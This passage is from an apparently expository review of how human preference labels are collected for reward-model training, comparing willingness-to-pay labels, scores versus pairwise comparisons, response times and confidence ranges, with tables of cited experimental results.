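The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment with experienced annotators. They gave both choices and payments for three prompts, then gave an overall preference between two models that differed only on those prompts. In this simple setting, ordinary DPO favours the model that wins more prompts, while the payment version favours the one with the larger total payment.

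The payment version selected the annotator's preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for ordinary DPO. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases. The published percentages suggest that the payment version was right in 32 of these, ordinary DPO was right in 4, and the annotator liked both models equally in the other 12.

People's stated payments therefore help predict which model they prefer. But each person gave both answers and may have wanted them to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several versions in pilots and expanded the one with promising results, so the advantage may be somewhat overstated.

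They then ran a full-scale simulation in which a reward model acted as the annotator. One language model learned from the exact difference in reward between two responses, and another only from which response scored higher. Learning from the differences led to a 50% higher average reward. It also gave better results after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. This shows how valuable accurate strength labels could be, but the simulated labels had no rounding, errors or inconsistency.

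Finally, they tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model, Mistral, on the real payments:

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
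| Arena-Hard win rate | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The payment version did better on important and substantive pairs and worse on style, which is the intended trade-off. These differences may not be reliable, because Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error and several of the scores are below the 50% that guessing would achieve. The results also depend heavily on β. At β = 0.01, the payment version favoured the preferred response 65.0% of the time, compared with 50.0% for ordinary DPO, but at β = 0.25 both figures were 34.0%. The payment version had the higher payment-weighted score at all three values of β.

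### Scoring against comparing

Payments and ratings both require a number, and people may find it easier to say which of two things is better. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on a crowdsourcing site. For each task, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each one either to give every item a number or to choose the larger item in each pair. They converted the numbers into comparisons and counted errors, treating a tie as half an error. Two of the tasks had no correct answers, so for those they measured how often people disagreed.

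| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
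| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing items was more accurate and faster than scoring them in every task. Rounding probably accounts for some of the scoring errors, because someone who guesses 500 miles for two different distances creates a tie. The time savings are partly due to the study design, since people who judged items in pairs seem to have given about half as many answers.

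The last two tasks most resemble judging a language model's responses, and comparing had an advantage of only five and two percentage points on them. The largest advantage was for distances between cities, where people may know which distance is greater without being able to estimate either one well in miles.

A comparison also contains less information than two scores. Shah and colleagues prove that the estimation error falls at the same rate in both formats as labels accumulate, so the better format depends on how noisy each one is. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) reaches the same conclusion. The bounds in the earlier proof are too loose to show at what noise levels one format becomes better than the other, and Shah and colleagues advise trying both on a few items with known answers.

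A standard calculation gives a rough estimate of how much information a choice between two responses keeps about their difference in quality. If the noise is normal and choosing is exactly as noisy as scoring both responses and subtracting, the choice keeps 64% of the information when the responses are equally good, but only 13% when their quality differs by two standard deviations of the noise. For close pairs, comparing is therefore more informative than scoring if it reduces the standard deviation of the noise by more than about 20%. Comparing is an inefficient way to measure large differences.

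People don't necessarily agree less on fine scores than on choices. For text responses, Broukhim and colleagues found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.23 for slider scores and 0.22 for choices with a tie option, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the slider scores rate single responses, while the choices compare two.

### When ratings and comparisons disagree

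Shah and colleagues could check most answers against the truth. For responses from a language model, the two formats may not even measure the same preference. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons of the same responses, with "equal" as an option. These are the results for 500 pairs that people judged in both formats:

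| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same response wins in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings, winner in the comparison | 27.5% |
| Winner in the ratings, tie in the comparison | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs. They would have agreed on about 33% by chance, given how often each format produced a tie or a win for either response.

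Coarse ratings can explain part of the third row. About 80% of the ratings were above the middle of the scale, and many responses got a 7, so raters had little room to separate good responses. But rounding does not easily explain why 17.5% of pairs had different ratings but tied in a direct comparison, or why 14.2% had one winner by rating and the other by direct comparison.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between annotators. When a fourth annotator compared responses that three others had judged, the fourth label matched the majority on only 62.7% of pairs, even with half credit when just one of the two labels was "equal". The format may also change which qualities people notice. In one example, people who compared two responses liked one for its density, while those who rated it alone marked it down for the same reason.

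Ratings and comparisons also rank reward models differently. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from GPT-3.5 Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small language model. People then judged the chosen responses against those of a reference model. When the judges compared responses directly, the ratings model raised the win rate from 33.9% to 39.2%, and the comparison model raised it to 45.1%. When the judges rated responses instead, the gains were 5 points for the ratings model and 4.3 for the comparison model.

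A benchmark based on comparisons may therefore favour reward models trained on comparisons. The comparison model was also trained on nearly twice as many labels, which could explain some of its larger gain under direct comparison but not why the order reversed.

### Response time as a sign of strength

Software can record how long an annotator takes without asking an extra question. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. Psychologists describe this with a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches one of two limits and triggers a choice. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a version in which evidence builds up at an average rate equal to the reward gap g, with limits at +1 and −1. This gives:

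P(first response wins) = σ(2g)

average decision time = tanh(g) / g

The function tanh(g) approaches 1 as g grows, and the average time is 1 when the gap is zero. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward measured in a different unit.

| Reward gap | Chance of choosing the better response | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
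| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

People's choices are nearly the same whether the gap is 2 or 4, but people should decide about twice as fast when it is 4. Response time would therefore be most informative about strong preferences, where choices are least informative. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) reports the same advantage. In theory, response times can also help a reward model adapt to a new group of people (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) or recover the average preference of anonymous annotators who disagree (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2026).

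Sawarni and colleagues found large gains in experiments, but all of their response times were simulated. Their most realistic test used about 500,000 images that people had compared, but they generated both the choices and the response times with an existing reward model.

Kaufmann and colleagues used response times from real annotators. Their method sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps. It uses only the order of times within each annotator's labels, so reading slowly in general does not count as uncertainty. With simulated times, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the Bradley–Terry model.

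They then applied it to MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses from language models and four people labelled each pair. The team also tried two other signs of strength, the annotators' own labels of "slight" or "clear" and the level of agreement among the four. These are the results on RewardBench 2, averaged over 30 training runs:

| Sign of strength | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
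|---|---|
| Response time | No useful signal |
| "Slight" or "clear" preference | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Agreement among four annotators | 3.0 points higher |

The crowdworkers also had to give reasons and answer other questions about each pair, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this obscured the link between time and strength. The weak result for stated strength may partly reflect its scale, which has only two levels and so cannot rank two "clear" preferences against each other. Agreement worked best, but it requires four labels for each pair.

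A long response time may also indicate either confusion or care. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) tracked annotators' mouse movements as they read and compared responses. Annotators agreed less on pairs that took longer to read, but they agreed more when they re-read a response.

An easy decision also isn't necessarily an important one. An annotator can spot a spelling mistake in a second but may need several minutes to check a drug dose. A reward model that treats fast choices as strong preferences would then give the spelling mistake more weight than the wrong dose. This inference from how the method works suggests that response time is a poor substitute for asking about importance.

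### Recording ranges and confidence

Annotators could also report their uncertainty by scoring a response as a range, such as 60 to 80, or by saying they are 70% sure that response B is better. The dementia survey found that a single number often hides a vague belief. A developer could train on ranges with the interval loss from survey statistics, which would give wide ranges less weight than narrow ones. The evidence that people can give useful ranges comes from surveys, not from reward-model training.

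Annotators should rate their confidence and the importance of the difference separately. An annotator who suspects that one response gives a wrong dose may be only 60% sure that the other is better, but such an error could be fatal. Another annotator may be certain that one response reads slightly better. A developer who converts confidence directly into a soft label would train the reward model to give the medical pair the smaller reward gap.

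Annotators would probably also round their confidence to multiples of 5, as survey respondents do. Sawarni and colleagues note that explicit confidence ratings make the task harder and the form more complicated.

### The formats side by side

| Format | What it records | Typical distortion | Cost | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | Quality of one response | Ties, and no room above the top rating | One rating per response | Preference datasets; Bansal and colleagues |
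| Typed score from 0 to 100 | Finer judgement of quality | Heaping, which varies between people | Slower than comparing | Surveys; Shah and colleagues |
| Slider with a hidden number | Finer judgement of quality | Imprecise positions and unmoved sliders | About nine people for a fairly reliable average | PRISM; Broukhim and colleagues |
| Binary choice | Which response is better | Forced choices between equals; no measure of importance | Quick and simple | Shah and colleagues; theorem by Whitfill and Slocum |
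| Several choices per pair | Share of people who agree | Unanimity looks the same for trivial and vital improvements | Several annotators per pair | Kaufmann and colleagues |
| Graded comparison | Direction and rough strength | Unclear steps and an open-ended top level | One more decision per pair | Training experiments with mixed results |
| Graded comparison with percentages | Estimated share of people who agree | Rounding to the nearest label | Annotators must estimate other people's preferences | Liu and colleagues, with simulated labels |
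| Willingness to pay | Importance of an improvement | Exaggeration, extreme values and possibly round sums | About 6% to 10% more time | Whitfill and Slocum, with five annotators |
| Response time | Ease of the decision | Reading speed, text length and fact-checking | Almost none | Good in simulations, poor on MultiPref |
| Range or confidence | Uncertainty | Heaping, and confusion with importance | A second answer | Surveys |

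A developer can mix comparisons with and without strength information in one training set, because the loss that Kaufmann and colleagues use becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss when that information is missing. One inexpensive design would collect graded comparisons for every pair and ask for a payment only when an annotator chooses "much better". The extra question would separate dangerous errors from responses that are merely bad, without slowing the other comparisons.
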